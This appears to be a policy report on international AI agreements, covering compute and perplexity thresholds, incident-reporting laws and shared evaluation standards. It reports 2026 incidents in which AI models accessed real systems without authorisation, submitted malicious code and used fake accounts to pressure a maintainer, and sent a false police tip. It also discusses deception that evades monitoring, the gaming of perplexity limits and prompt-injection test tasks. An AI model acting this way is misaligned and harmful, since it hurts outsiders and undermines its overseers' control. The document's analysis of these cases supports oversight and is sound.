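- **Between 10^22 and 10^24**, the developer must hand over its training code and data for review before it starts. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing, and the developer may use only methods on an approved list. If the model shows worrying abilities, a technical body can order a pause.
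- **Above 10^24**, training is illegal, apart from exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

The upper line is a tenth of the European notification threshold and a hundredth of the American one. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 used 64 times as much training compute as the upper line. People could keep using existing models, but developers could train them further with no more than 10^23 FLOP. The later training in the 400-billion-parameter example would use nearly a hundred times that amount.

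Scher and colleagues also want to ban research into better training methods, because a fixed compute limit would otherwise allow more capable models every year. They admit that this is controversial and that the political will for their agreement does not exist.

Other treaty designs that *International Agreements on AI Safety* reviews start regulating at thresholds from 10^21 FLOP (Miotti and Wasil) to 10^25 (the campaign group PauseAI). Some reserve larger training runs for a joint international laboratory. Tolga Bilge's treaty does this above 10^23 FLOP and bars everyone, including the laboratory, from exceeding 2.5 × 10^25. The thresholds differ mainly because they serve different purposes. One that triggers a ban has to be low enough to stop development before it becomes dangerous, while the threshold for paperwork can be set almost anywhere.

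| Design | Main trigger | Heaviest consequence | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | Each company's own thresholds | No development or release | The company |
| CFG | Compute and three named abilities | Left to national rules | National regulators |
| IDAIS | Early-warning capability thresholds | No further training or release without approval | National authorities and independent experts |
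| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | Compute, then audits | Pause in development | AI safety institutes |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Ban on larger training runs | A technical body, subject to American and Chinese vetoes |

### A common limit based on prediction

In September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different trigger. In *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), he called for "widely mandated safety bars for continued development" that auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce. He wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

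*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) followed on 22 November and proposed a way to measure progress. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is, after pretraining, about the next token of a text. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Lower is better. OpenAI reports perplexity as a logarithm. Pachocki wants companies to share this measure and base common safety standards on it.

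The Rupture Brief reports that GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 on OpenAI's test text, a collection of internal code that the company keeps out of training. Models began solving open mathematical problems when log-perplexity reached about 0.76. If the logarithms are natural, those figures correspond to perplexities of about 2.7 and 2.1. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.70 and 0.68, a perplexity of about 2.0, but says he does not know what they will be.

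*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki's proposal for "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would not cross the first limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone. Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the practice of having people or other models read the reasoning that an AI model writes out before it answers. He reports that OpenAI can rely on this practice less and less.

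Perplexity has a clear advantage over compute because it still shows a model's improvement when a better training method lets the developer stay below a compute threshold. Developers can also measure it before the later stages of training. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR calling perplexity a natural metric to "create limits around".

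Comparing scores between companies is harder. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total log-perplexity of 76. A model that splits the passage into 100 tokens scores 0.76, while one that splits it into 130 scores 0.58 and appears to have passed Pachocki's danger zone already. OpenAI staff replied that adjusting for this is easy, and it is if everyone divides by the number of characters instead. The companies would also need to test on the same text. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, pointed out on 4 December that each company now uses its own private code. A treaty's technical body could keep a secret test text for all of them.

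The larger problem is that the measure covers only pretraining, which no choice of text would fix. In Kaplan's figures, which The Rupture Brief reports, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same log-perplexity, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of capability because o1 had much more reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's pretraining score barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years later, although the later model was far more capable. Kaplan warns that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path".

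A developer close to the limit could also cheat. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman argues that it would be easy to worsen a model's perplexity while barely harming the abilities that matter. He also objects that companies would keep discovering better methods while they waited, so anyone who stole those methods could immediately exceed the limit.

Altman and Brockman took up the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The education writer Stephen Downes (2026), in a piece of the same title, quotes its call for "evolving limits" and concludes that this is a fancy way of saying there are none. That is too harsh on Pachocki, who asks for a specific first limit and milestone, though he has so far supplied neither. *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises*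 (Fauchet, 2026) raises the most important question for a treaty, which is whether companies, governments or an independent body would check compliance.

Perplexity would work better as a trigger for an early stage of scrutiny than for a halt. A model that reached a record low perplexity could go straight to independent testing, even if its compute was modest. If the testers found nothing alarming, the false alarm would have done little harm.

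### Are the lines arbitrary, and do they slow useful work?

Critics can fairly call any such threshold arbitrary, as they could a speed limit, because no particular danger begins at 10^26 FLOP or at a ten-point rise in a laboratory trial. Hooker made this criticism of the compute thresholds already in law. CFG replies that experts in radiology and food safety also set interim limits by consensus when experimental data were scarce, and that imperfect thresholds protect the public better than none.

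That reply works for registration and testing, where a badly placed threshold wastes some of a developer's time and money. It is much weaker for a ban. Under a fixed limit of 10^24 FLOP, a company with excellent safeguards would have to stop at the same point as a careless one, even if every test showed its model was harmless. Scher and colleagues answer that nobody can reliably predict when dangerous abilities will appear, and that a treaty has to act before training produces them. Once a dangerous model exists, governments would have to control who runs it as well as who trains new ones, which would be far more intrusive. Their argument is persuasive if a single failure could be irreversible. If most failures would leave time to respond, the ladder provides much of the same protection with less burden.

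Delay can also be dangerous. Pachocki says the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly is that they are needed to defend against other AI, for example by finding and repairing weaknesses in critical software before attackers exploit them. A halt that applied only to law-abiding developers would increase this danger. The ladder reduces the problem by exempting most developers. Lehane wants the duties to cover only "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" at the frontier, not start-ups or academic researchers. An authority could also allow a halted model to be used for defence in a secure facility while keeping it closed to the public.

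### How a halt would end

Designers of AI agreements have paid more attention to stopping development than to restarting it. A halt on a single model could end once the developer fixed the fault that caused the halt and submitted a new safety case. A general limit is harder to lift because there is no single fault to fix.

Pachocki would lift his first limit once companies reached their monitoring milestone. Scher and colleagues suggest much stricter conditions, including a record of solving alignment problems over several years and broad agreement that the methods work on superintelligence. They think this could take decades. Stein-Perlman doubts that anyone currently has a way to get strong evidence that resuming is safe, and Finke found the same difficulty.

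Governments will hesitate to agree to a halt if they cannot see how it would end, and the country in the lead will suspect its rivals of prolonging it. The agreement should therefore state what evidence would allow work to resume, in the same article as the trigger for the halt, and name the body that will judge that evidence. If the United States and China both had to consent before work could resume, either could make a temporary halt permanent.

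## Which incidents would have to be reported, to whom and how fast?

Palacio wants incident reporting to be mandatory. It already is in California and the European Union, and it will be in New York and Illinois from January 2027. The American laws mostly apply only after someone has been killed or injured, and developers had no clear duty under them to report any of the best-known AI incidents of 2026. The European rules cover more. None of these laws requires the authority that receives a report to warn governments elsewhere, so a treaty would have to add that requirement.

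### What counts in the American states

The State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) requires frontier developers to report any "critical safety incident", which means one of four things:

- Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights without permission, alters them or takes them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
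- A developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

A "catastrophic risk" is the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in damage. To count, the incident must involve a model that gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escapes its developer's or user's control.

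These conditions leave large gaps. Only the fourth item covers a warning sign before any harm occurs. If thieves copied the weights of the world's most capable model, the developer would not have to report it until somebody was hurt. An AI agent that did $900 million of damage to a bank's computers would probably not count either, nor would a model that helped a terrorist injure 40 people. The commentary that GCSP reposted lists theft of weights and loss of control among the incidents that Californian developers must report, but omits the condition that someone be hurt.

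A Californian developer must report a qualifying incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. The report need only give the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the company was using the model internally. Members of the public can report incidents too. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, but from January 2027 the Office must produce an annual summary without names.

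The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrote the RAISE Act, uses the same four-part definition but cuts the deadline to 72 hours. The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or knows enough to reasonably believe that one has. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the enacted form of SB 315, also gives developers 72 hours from when they reasonably believe an incident has occurred. Both acts keep California's 24-hour rule for imminent danger.

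### Europe's four deadlines

Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the European AI Office without undue delay, and to national authorities where appropriate. The Act's definition of a serious incident covers even a single death, serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment.

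The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can sign as a way of showing that they comply, turns "undue delay" into a number of days. The version on artificialintelligenceact.eu sets these deadlines for the first report:

| What the model led to | Days allowed |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights and cyberattacks | 5 |
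| A death | 10 |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 |

A developer gets more time to report a death than a power failure, probably because a power failure or cyberattack may still be spreading and an early warning can limit it. The deadline runs from when the developer learns that its model was involved, or was reasonably likely to have been. While the incident continues, the developer sends an update at least every four weeks. It submits a final report, including a root cause analysis, within 60 days of the incident's resolution.

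The Code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. Developers do not have to report near misses separately, but a report on a serious incident should include any pattern of related near misses. If a near miss undermines the argument that a model's risks are acceptable, the developer may also have to revise the model's safety documentation and send the new version to the AI Office within five business days of its approval. The authorities may therefore learn of a near miss weeks late, in the middle of a long technical document. The Code does not require anyone to publish incident reports.

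These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). The Commission issued a form for the reports in November 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*). Article 73 of the Act creates a separate reporting duty for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The Commission's draft guidance on that duty does not cover frontier models (European Commission, 2025).

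### China's much shorter clock

China's AI frameworks call for rapid reporting of serious incidents, according to the commentary that GCSP reposted, but the TC260 framework is only guidance. The clearest binding duty comes from the Cyberspace Administration of China's measures on reporting cybersecurity incidents, which have applied to network operators in general since November 2025. Operators of critical infrastructure must report within one hour of discovering an incident, and most other companies within four.

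The Chinese measures sort incidents into four levels and require reports of all but the lowest. The second-lowest level includes direct losses above 5 million yuan (roughly $700,000), while California's threshold for property damage is $1 billion.

The measures are much narrower in another way, because they concern harm to networks and data. If a Chinese company's agent broke into a hospital's computers, the hospital would have to report it, but it is doubtful whether the company would, since its own network would be unharmed. A model deceiving its developer would probably not count as an incident.

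| Rule | Deadline | Who receives the report | What others can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services | Annual summary from 2027 |
| New York RAISE Act | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Annual summary from 2028 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 72 hours | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | Annual summary from 2029 |
| EU Code of Practice | 2 to 15 days | AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities | Nothing required |
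| China's cybersecurity measures | 1 to 4 hours for most companies | Usually the provincial cyberspace office | Nothing required |

### When the clock starts

Suppose thieves copy a model's weights on 1 March, the developer's staff find good evidence of it on 10 March, and investigators confirm it on 20 March. Leaving aside the American condition that someone be hurt, New York and Illinois would require a report by 13 March and the EU by 15 March. California would require one by 25 March if the evidence of 10 March counts as discovery, or by 4 April if only confirmation does. "Reasonable belief" is better wording for a treaty than "discovery", because a company can gain ten days in California by calling its investigation unfinished.

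No rule counts the reporting deadline from the theft itself, since a developer cannot report what it has not noticed. That is fair, but it rewards developers that do not look very hard. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how long discovery can take even for a company that does look. In four cybersecurity tests, Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. A first search of about 141,000 transcripts found three of the incidents. The fourth, from January, was in a transcript that the search missed and that Anthropic came across only in August.

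Under any of these laws, the reporting period for the January incident would have started about seven months late. A treaty could reduce such delays by separately requiring developers to keep records of what their models do and to search those records at fixed intervals. This is feasible for a large developer. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review 9.2 million of them more closely, and found nothing else as serious.

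### The incidents of 2026

On 28 July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, detected a problem during a cybersecurity test. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that AISI then reviewed 122 runs of one exercise and found that a model had acted against real people or organisations in ten of them. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

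In the most severe case, according to AISI (2026), Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The code never became part of the project, and AISI found no evidence of harm. AISI published its first report on 4 August, a week after detection. AISI had deliberately left internet access on and the developers' cyber safeguards off, and it acknowledged that these choices partly enabled the behaviour.

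Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, reported that Claude had, among other things, run commands on a server and submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Some of the sites involved belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic described the impact as minimal, briefed the White House and notified each agency.

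Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026) reports that on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a Philadelphia police website a tip that falsely suggested knowledge of an unsolved murder. The tip ended up as spam and never reached the police. Anthropic told the police about it on 7 October, 81 days later. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the authorities criticised the company for taking two months to report it.

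| Incident | American state laws | EU Code | States with a reason to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| July test of Mythos 5 | Not reportable | Arguable, within 5 days | Britain, the United States, the maintainer's country |
| Four intrusions disclosed in July and September | Not reportable | Stronger case, within 5 days | The United States and the system owners' countries |
| Website actions disclosed in October | Not reportable | Probably not reportable | The United States, for the government sites |
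| False tip in Philadelphia | Not reportable | Not reportable | The United States |

Only California's law was in force at the time, but the other two state laws would have led to the same results. Nobody was hurt, so three of the four parts of the incident definition do not apply. The fourth applies only if a model deceives its own developer, and Mythos 5 deceived a stranger. Haiku 4.5 is a small model and may not be a frontier model under the laws. California encourages reports about models that are not frontier models but does not require them.

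In Europe, whether Anthropic had to report the July test depends on two doubtful points. The Code counts cyberattacks as serious breaches, but a failed attack may be only a near miss. Mythos 5 would also have to count as being on the European market. If the test was reportable and Anthropic learned of the problem on the same day as AISI, its report was due on 2 August, the day the Commission gained its enforcement powers. If Anthropic first heard on 4 August, it had until 9 August. The four intrusions succeeded, so they fit "serious cybersecurity breach" better. If Anthropic recognised the January incident in August, as its account implies, that report was due by 5 September at the latest.

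No law required AISI to report anything, because all these duties fall on developers. AISI published an account anyway, but a laboratory run by a less open government might not. A treaty should therefore place the duty on whoever is running the model as well as on its developer.

Developers should also have to notify the affected people or organisations directly, by the same deadline. In the Philadelphia case, a report to a national AI authority would have done little to help the police, who could have checked their records as soon as they knew what to look for. Anthropic says it notified everyone affected by the four intrusions, which suggests the duty is realistic.

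Anthropic and AISI published all of this without any clear legal duty to do so, but they chose the timing and level of detail, and outsiders cannot tell how many incidents other developers found but did not disclose. Voluntary disclosure also discourages openness, because the company that publishes the most looks the most dangerous.

### Near misses and the lesson of aviation

The 1974 crash of TWA Flight 514 is a strong argument for reporting failures that hurt nobody. The plane hit a mountain near Washington on 1 December after its crew misunderstood an approach clearance, and all 92 people on board died. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake at the same place and narrowly avoided crashing. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed to pass the warning to TWA's.

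The United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. Pilots, controllers and mechanics send confidential reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA's analysts look for urgent hazards, remove details that would identify the reporter, and put the rest in a public database. The aviation regulator waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days. Accidents and crimes are not protected.

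NASA has received well over a million reports and sent out thousands of alerts. Nobody can calculate how many crashes this prevented, because aircraft, training and air traffic control improved over the same period. The reports are also not a reliable measure of how common a hazard is, since people choose whether to send them. But they have given airlines a steady supply of warnings based on one another's mistakes, which AI developers do not have.

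Confidentiality would be harder to preserve in AI than in aviation. There are hundreds of thousands of pilots, but only a handful of companies build frontier models, so even a summary of the July test without names would have pointed to one or two of them. An AI reporting system would therefore have to rely more on protecting those who report from punishment. The office that receives the reports should also be separate from the one that imposes fines.

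Microsoft's policy paper *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) recommends a similar division. Developers would have to report defined critical incidents, and would share near misses, vulnerabilities and warning signs through a protected channel. Microsoft develops AI models and would benefit from that protection, but the division is sensible because fear of a fine discourages disclosure.

The hardest question is which channel should receive a case like the July test. If "near miss" means anything that caused no serious harm, developers could choose whether to report stolen weights or a failed attack on a stranger. They should have to report both, regardless of harm. The definition suggested in the commentary that GCSP reposted counts stolen weights even if nobody is hurt, and it also covers deception that gets past safety measures. But it counts an autonomous cyberattack only if it causes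 actual harm, so the attempt on the software project would qualify only as behaviour "outside intended limits". That phrase is broad enough to cover the Philadelphia tip too.

If an incident report could later help someone sue, the developer's lawyers will advise it to write as little as possible. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that the Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing, but doubts whether this will hold in practice. Under international rules, air accident investigations aim only to prevent future accidents, not to assign blame. An AI treaty could go further and bar courts from using the report as evidence, while still letting them use the company's logs. Victims could then still sue, and reporting would not leave the developer worse off. The treaty would penalize concealment and false statements.

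### How to rank incidents

A broad reporting duty could send authorities more reports than they can review. Anthropic's wide search flagged 9.2 million transcripts, among which it found only four serious incidents. If developers reported everything their automatic monitors flagged, no office would find those four. The American states have the opposite problem, because they define incidents so narrowly that their annual summaries may contain almost none.

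The nuclear industry ranks its events on the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES), which dates from 1990. It has seven levels, from an anomaly to a major accident, and each is meant to be about ten times as severe as the one below. Chernobyl and Fukushima were both rated level 7. The scale also covers near misses that released no radiation but weakened a plant's layers of protection, which can be rated as high as level 3.

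The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) gave governments and journalists a common way to describe the severity of nuclear events, which was its main purpose. It works less well during an emergency. Japan first rated Fukushima at level 4, then at 5, and raised it to 7 only a month after the accident began. States also rate their own events, and a government may prefer a low rating. Ratings in an AI treaty should be provisional, and urgent warnings should go out without waiting for a rating.

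A scale for AI would rely more on judgement, because no instrument measures harm from AI the way detectors measure radiation. But developers already make such comparisons. Anthropic called the behaviour in its October report "significantly less severe" than the earlier intrusions. The Paris Call includes a promise on incident classification, which could produce a common version. One possible scale, with invented levels, would look like this:

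| Level | Meaning | Case from 2026 | Who would be told |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unintended act that affects outsiders, with trivial effects | The false tip | Those affected |
| 2 | Serious attack or failure of control that does no serious harm | The July test | Also the national authority |
| 3 | Successful intrusion, stolen weights or continuing loss of control | The four intrusions | Also the states affected |
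| 4 | Deaths, or major disruption of critical infrastructure | None of the above | All parties |
| 5 | Catastrophe in more than one country | None | All parties, at once |

Critics could reasonably argue that stolen weights belong at a higher level, because the harm comes later and nobody can take the copy back. The level could depend on what the stolen model can do. For example, the theft of a model that had crossed a hazard threshold for biological weapons would be a level 4 event even before anyone used the model.

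### From one government to another

American law does not require incident reports to be shared with foreign governments. California's Attorney General and Office of Emergency Services may send reports to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies and the federal government. New York's office may send them to "other governmental entities", which on a generous reading could include a foreign ministry, but it does not have to. If a Californian model caused an emergency in Brazil, the Brazilian government would have no right under these laws to be told about it.

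The closest precedent is the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. After the explosion at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986, the Soviet government said nothing publicly for two days, until workers at a Swedish power station detected the radiation. States adopted the convention five months after the accident. A state must notify others "forthwith" if an accident may send a significant amount of radiation across a border. The state can notify them directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency, and must say what happened, when and where. Each state also names a contact point that is available at all times.

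The convention created a network of contacts that did not exist before Chernobyl, and governments rehearse using it. The convention's weakness is that the state where an accident occurs decides whether to notify others. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across much of Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, but Russia denied any accident there, and no state has accepted responsibility.

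Neighbouring countries can detect the radioactive cloud from a reactor fire, but an AI incident may leave nothing they could measure. A government could therefore keep a theft of model weights secret far more easily. Reports from employees and victims would have to make up for some of the missing evidence. California's law provides for incident reports from the public, as do the New York and Illinois laws that take effect in January 2027, and other countries could copy these provisions.

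The 1986 convention is also designed for accidents where one country is responsible and its neighbours are at risk. AI incidents often involve several countries, as in the July test, where a British body ran an American company's model against a person who could have lived anywhere. Civil aviation has a better system, in which the country where an accident happens notifies the countries where the aircraft was registered, designed and built, and where its operator is based. For AI, the country that first learns of an incident could notify the countries where the developer is based, where the model was running and where the victims are.

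**How fast.** European aviation rules allow 72 hours, the nuclear convention requires immediate notice, and governments have 24 hours to tell the World Health Organization about a possible international health emergency once they have assessed it. The commentary that GCSP reposted is therefore only partly right to defend a 72-hour window as the practice in aviation, nuclear power and public health. The difference probably comes from who is reporting. A company needs time to find out what happened, while a government that already has the company's report mainly has to pass it on. If the developer had 72 hours and its government another 24, other states would hear within four days. That would be too slow if a model were still attacking hospitals, so at levels 4 and 5 the developer should have 24 hours and the government should pass the report on immediately.

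**Secrecy.** Governments have good reasons to withhold some details. Anthropic did not name the organisations in its October report, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. A full report of a successful attack could also show others how to repeat it. The first notice to other states should therefore be short and leave out names and methods. It would give the type and time of the event, whether it is continuing, and how other states should protect themselves. The nuclear convention also lets a state share information in confidence.

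Theft of model weights is harder to handle because the thief may be another party to the treaty. Notifying every government would then alert the thief that the theft had been detected. A treaty could let a state delay notice to a party it suspects, but the United States and China might use this exception against each other every time. Limiting the delay to perhaps 14 days and requiring immediate notice to the treaty's technical body would reduce this abuse but not eliminate it.

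Incident notices are more useful if every state fills in the same fields. The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, published a common reporting framework for AI incidents in February 2025. Its 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory, include what happened, who was harmed, how severe the harm was and what kind of AI was involved. The European Commission wants its own reporting to align with the framework.

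The framework is voluntary, sets no deadline and does not require anyone to send a report to another state. It also covers all kinds of AI, from hiring software to chatbots, so a treaty would need extra fields for frontier models, such as whether anyone took the weights and whether the developer can still shut the model down. China is not a member of the OECD and may prefer a form that the treaty's parties write themselves, even if most of the fields are the same. The IDAIS statement, which Chinese and other scientists backed, proposed that national authorities agree on incident reporting and contingency plans through an international body. That body could also write the form.

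### A possible reporting article

Most of the wording could come from existing rules:

- **What counts:** developers must report any death, serious injury, major damage or disruption of critical infrastructure to which a frontier model materially contributed. They must also report stolen weights, unauthorised attacks on outsiders and serious evasion of human control, even if nobody was hurt.
- **Who reports:** the duty falls on the developer and on anyone else who was running the model, including a government body.
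- **When:** they have 72 hours from reasonable belief, or 24 hours if lives are at risk or the incident is continuing to spread.
- **To whom:** they report to one national office and notify those affected. At level 3 or above, the office informs the other states concerned within 24 hours, and immediately in an emergency.
- **Near misses:** developers can report other failures to a confidential channel that has no power to punish. The channel circulates the lessons every month.
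- **Records:** developers keep logs for five years and search them for unreported incidents every three months.
- **Publication:** the technical body publishes an annual count by level and type, and a full account of each serious incident once the developer has fixed the weakness.

Developers would resist the first item most, because it would have made at least five of this year's incidents reportable (the four intrusions and the July test). Governments may object more to the second, which would apply to military and intelligence agencies. Few states would agree to tell foreign governments within four days that one of their models had attacked the wrong target. States would probably agree only if military models were exempt, but accidents with those models could be among the most dangerous. The nuclear convention handled a similar problem by making it voluntary to report accidents with nuclear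 weapons, and the five recognised nuclear powers said they would report them.

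## What would shared evaluation standards have to settle?

If a test result decides what a developer must do next, the same model should get roughly the same result whichever government tests it. This consistency is hard to achieve. In October and November 2024, the AI safety institutes of the United States, Britain and Singapore each gave Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, the same primary-school maths problems after showing it eight worked examples. The scores they recorded differed by more than five percentage points, according to Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024).

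The teams then shared their code and read the transcripts together. Their programs had extracted the final answer from the model's text in different ways, and the teams had set different limits on how long the model could reason. Correcting for these differences raised Singapore's score from 89.9% to 96.2%, close to the American 96.4% and the British 94.8%.

A reading test produced a wider gap, this time without anyone making a mistake. The British institute gave the model basic instructions and got a score of 73.3 out of 100. Singapore's testers added four examples and got 77.5. The American testers refined their instructions for this test, had the model reason step by step, and got 82.7. The model would have crossed a treaty threshold of 80 only in the American test.

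These were harmless tests of a published model, and the experts who ran them met every week. The United States and China would have to agree on tests of far more dangerous abilities, in models that neither wants to show the other.

### The Network's three exercises

The three institutes ran that pilot for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which governments set up in November 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. After a meeting in San Diego, the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, according to Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*. The new name omits "safety", and UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in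 AI evaluations* describes a matching change of focus towards the science behind evaluations.

The Network has published three joint exercises.

| Exercise | Who took part | Who ran the models | What they tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | United States, Britain and Singapore, with advice from other members | The same three | Maths, reading, and knowledge in 14 languages |
| February 2025 | Every member except the United States | Singapore | Safeguards in ten languages |
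| July 2025 | Every member except the United States | Mainly Singapore for fraud and data leaks; Britain, the EU and Australia for hacking | AI agents |

Singapore, Japan and Britain led the second exercise. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) presented the exercise's first results in Paris. The exercise also compared human graders with an AI model acting as a judge, according to a fuller account, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026).

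*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the third and most ambitious exercise, in which two models worked as agents on 156 tasks in each of nine languages. In some tasks, the request was openly harmful, such as finding a fake passport. In others, the request was innocent, but a file the agent had to read contained hidden instructions to send the user's data or money to a stranger.

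On average, one model behaved safely in about 46% of tasks and the other in about 23%. These rates were well below those in the second exercise, which used ordinary conversation. But the models and tasks also differed, so the drop does not prove that a model becomes less safe when it works as an agent. The institutes cared more about the method than the scores, and found faults at nearly every stage.

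### From the threat to the instructions

Two institutes that want to compare results must first agree on which threat they are testing for. Otherwise, both could report a "cyber score" when one tested whether a model helps a novice write convincing phishing emails and the other tested whether a model can break into a well-defended network unaided.

They then need the same tasks, or tasks whose difficulty they have compared. The hacking part of the third exercise used two sets of practice puzzles in which the agent has to find a hidden string of text. The two models succeeded in about 57% and 68% of attempts on one set, InterCode, but in only about 8% and 11% on the other, Cybench, which has professional-level puzzles. The choice of puzzles affected the results more than anything else the testers varied.

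The tasks also have to work. One InterCode puzzle told agents to open "encrypt.txt" when the file was named "encrypt.py", and that error alone caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of technical faults, such as missing files, in 40% of one model's failed attempts and 13% of the other's. A capable agent could have worked around many of these faults, but an institute that overlooked them might report a model as less dangerous than it is.

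Shared standards would also have to settle how to identify the model being tested. A name such as "Llama 3.1" is not enough, because companies that host a model may compress its weights or reduce how much text it can take in, which can change its abilities. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide for outside testers, therefore recommends recording the version, the host, the settings and whether the safeguards were on.

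A treaty would need results from testing each model both with and without its safeguards, and should never let a country submit one in place of the other. Testing without safeguards measures what the model could do for someone who stole its weights, while testing with them measures what an ordinary customer could get from it.

Reasoning effort, or how long a model works on a problem before answering, can matter just as much. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on questions that most people find easy. On the strictest measure, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 35% at low effort and 68% at its highest. GPT-6 Astra scored only 2.5 points lower at low effort than at its highest. Because the effect varies so much between models, testers cannot correct for it with a single formula.

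The American reading score shows what elicitation can add. Testers can overdo it, though, by adjusting their instructions until they fit the particular questions in the test. To prevent this, the Network suggests dividing the tasks into separate groups. With 100 tasks, for example, testers might explore with five, refine their instructions on 70 and keep 25 unseen for the final score. This guards against an inflated score but makes the result imprecise, since a score of 50% on 25 tasks has a margin of error of about 20 points either way. Countries that share a standard for elicitation will therefore need far more tasks than most dangerous subjects have, or will have to accept rough results.

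Evaluators do not need to give every model identical instructions. If a prompt suits one model and confuses another, giving both the same prompt measures how well the prompt fits each model. For dangerous abilities, it would be fairer to give each model the same amount of expert time and computing power and let the testers find what works best.

### How many attempts count

A model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, even with identical instructions. Suppose it answers a question correctly five times out of six. Three reasonable scores follow:

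- The chance that a single answer is right is 5/6, or 83%.
- The chance that at least one of four answers is right is 100%, because only one of the six was wrong.
- The chance that all four are right is 5/15, or 33%, because 15 different sets of four can be drawn from the six, and only five of them avoid the wrong answer.

Kelly and colleagues at Google applied this idea to 544 questions in 136 families. Each family has four versions of the same problem with small changes, such as different names or colours. For the strictest score, a model has to answer all four versions correctly four times each, or 16 correct answers in a row.

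The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. On the strict measure they averaged 86%, ranging from 92% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 81% for Gemini 4 Carbon. Small differences between models also grew, with Claude Opus 5.5 trailing GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on single tries and 29.4 on the strict measure.

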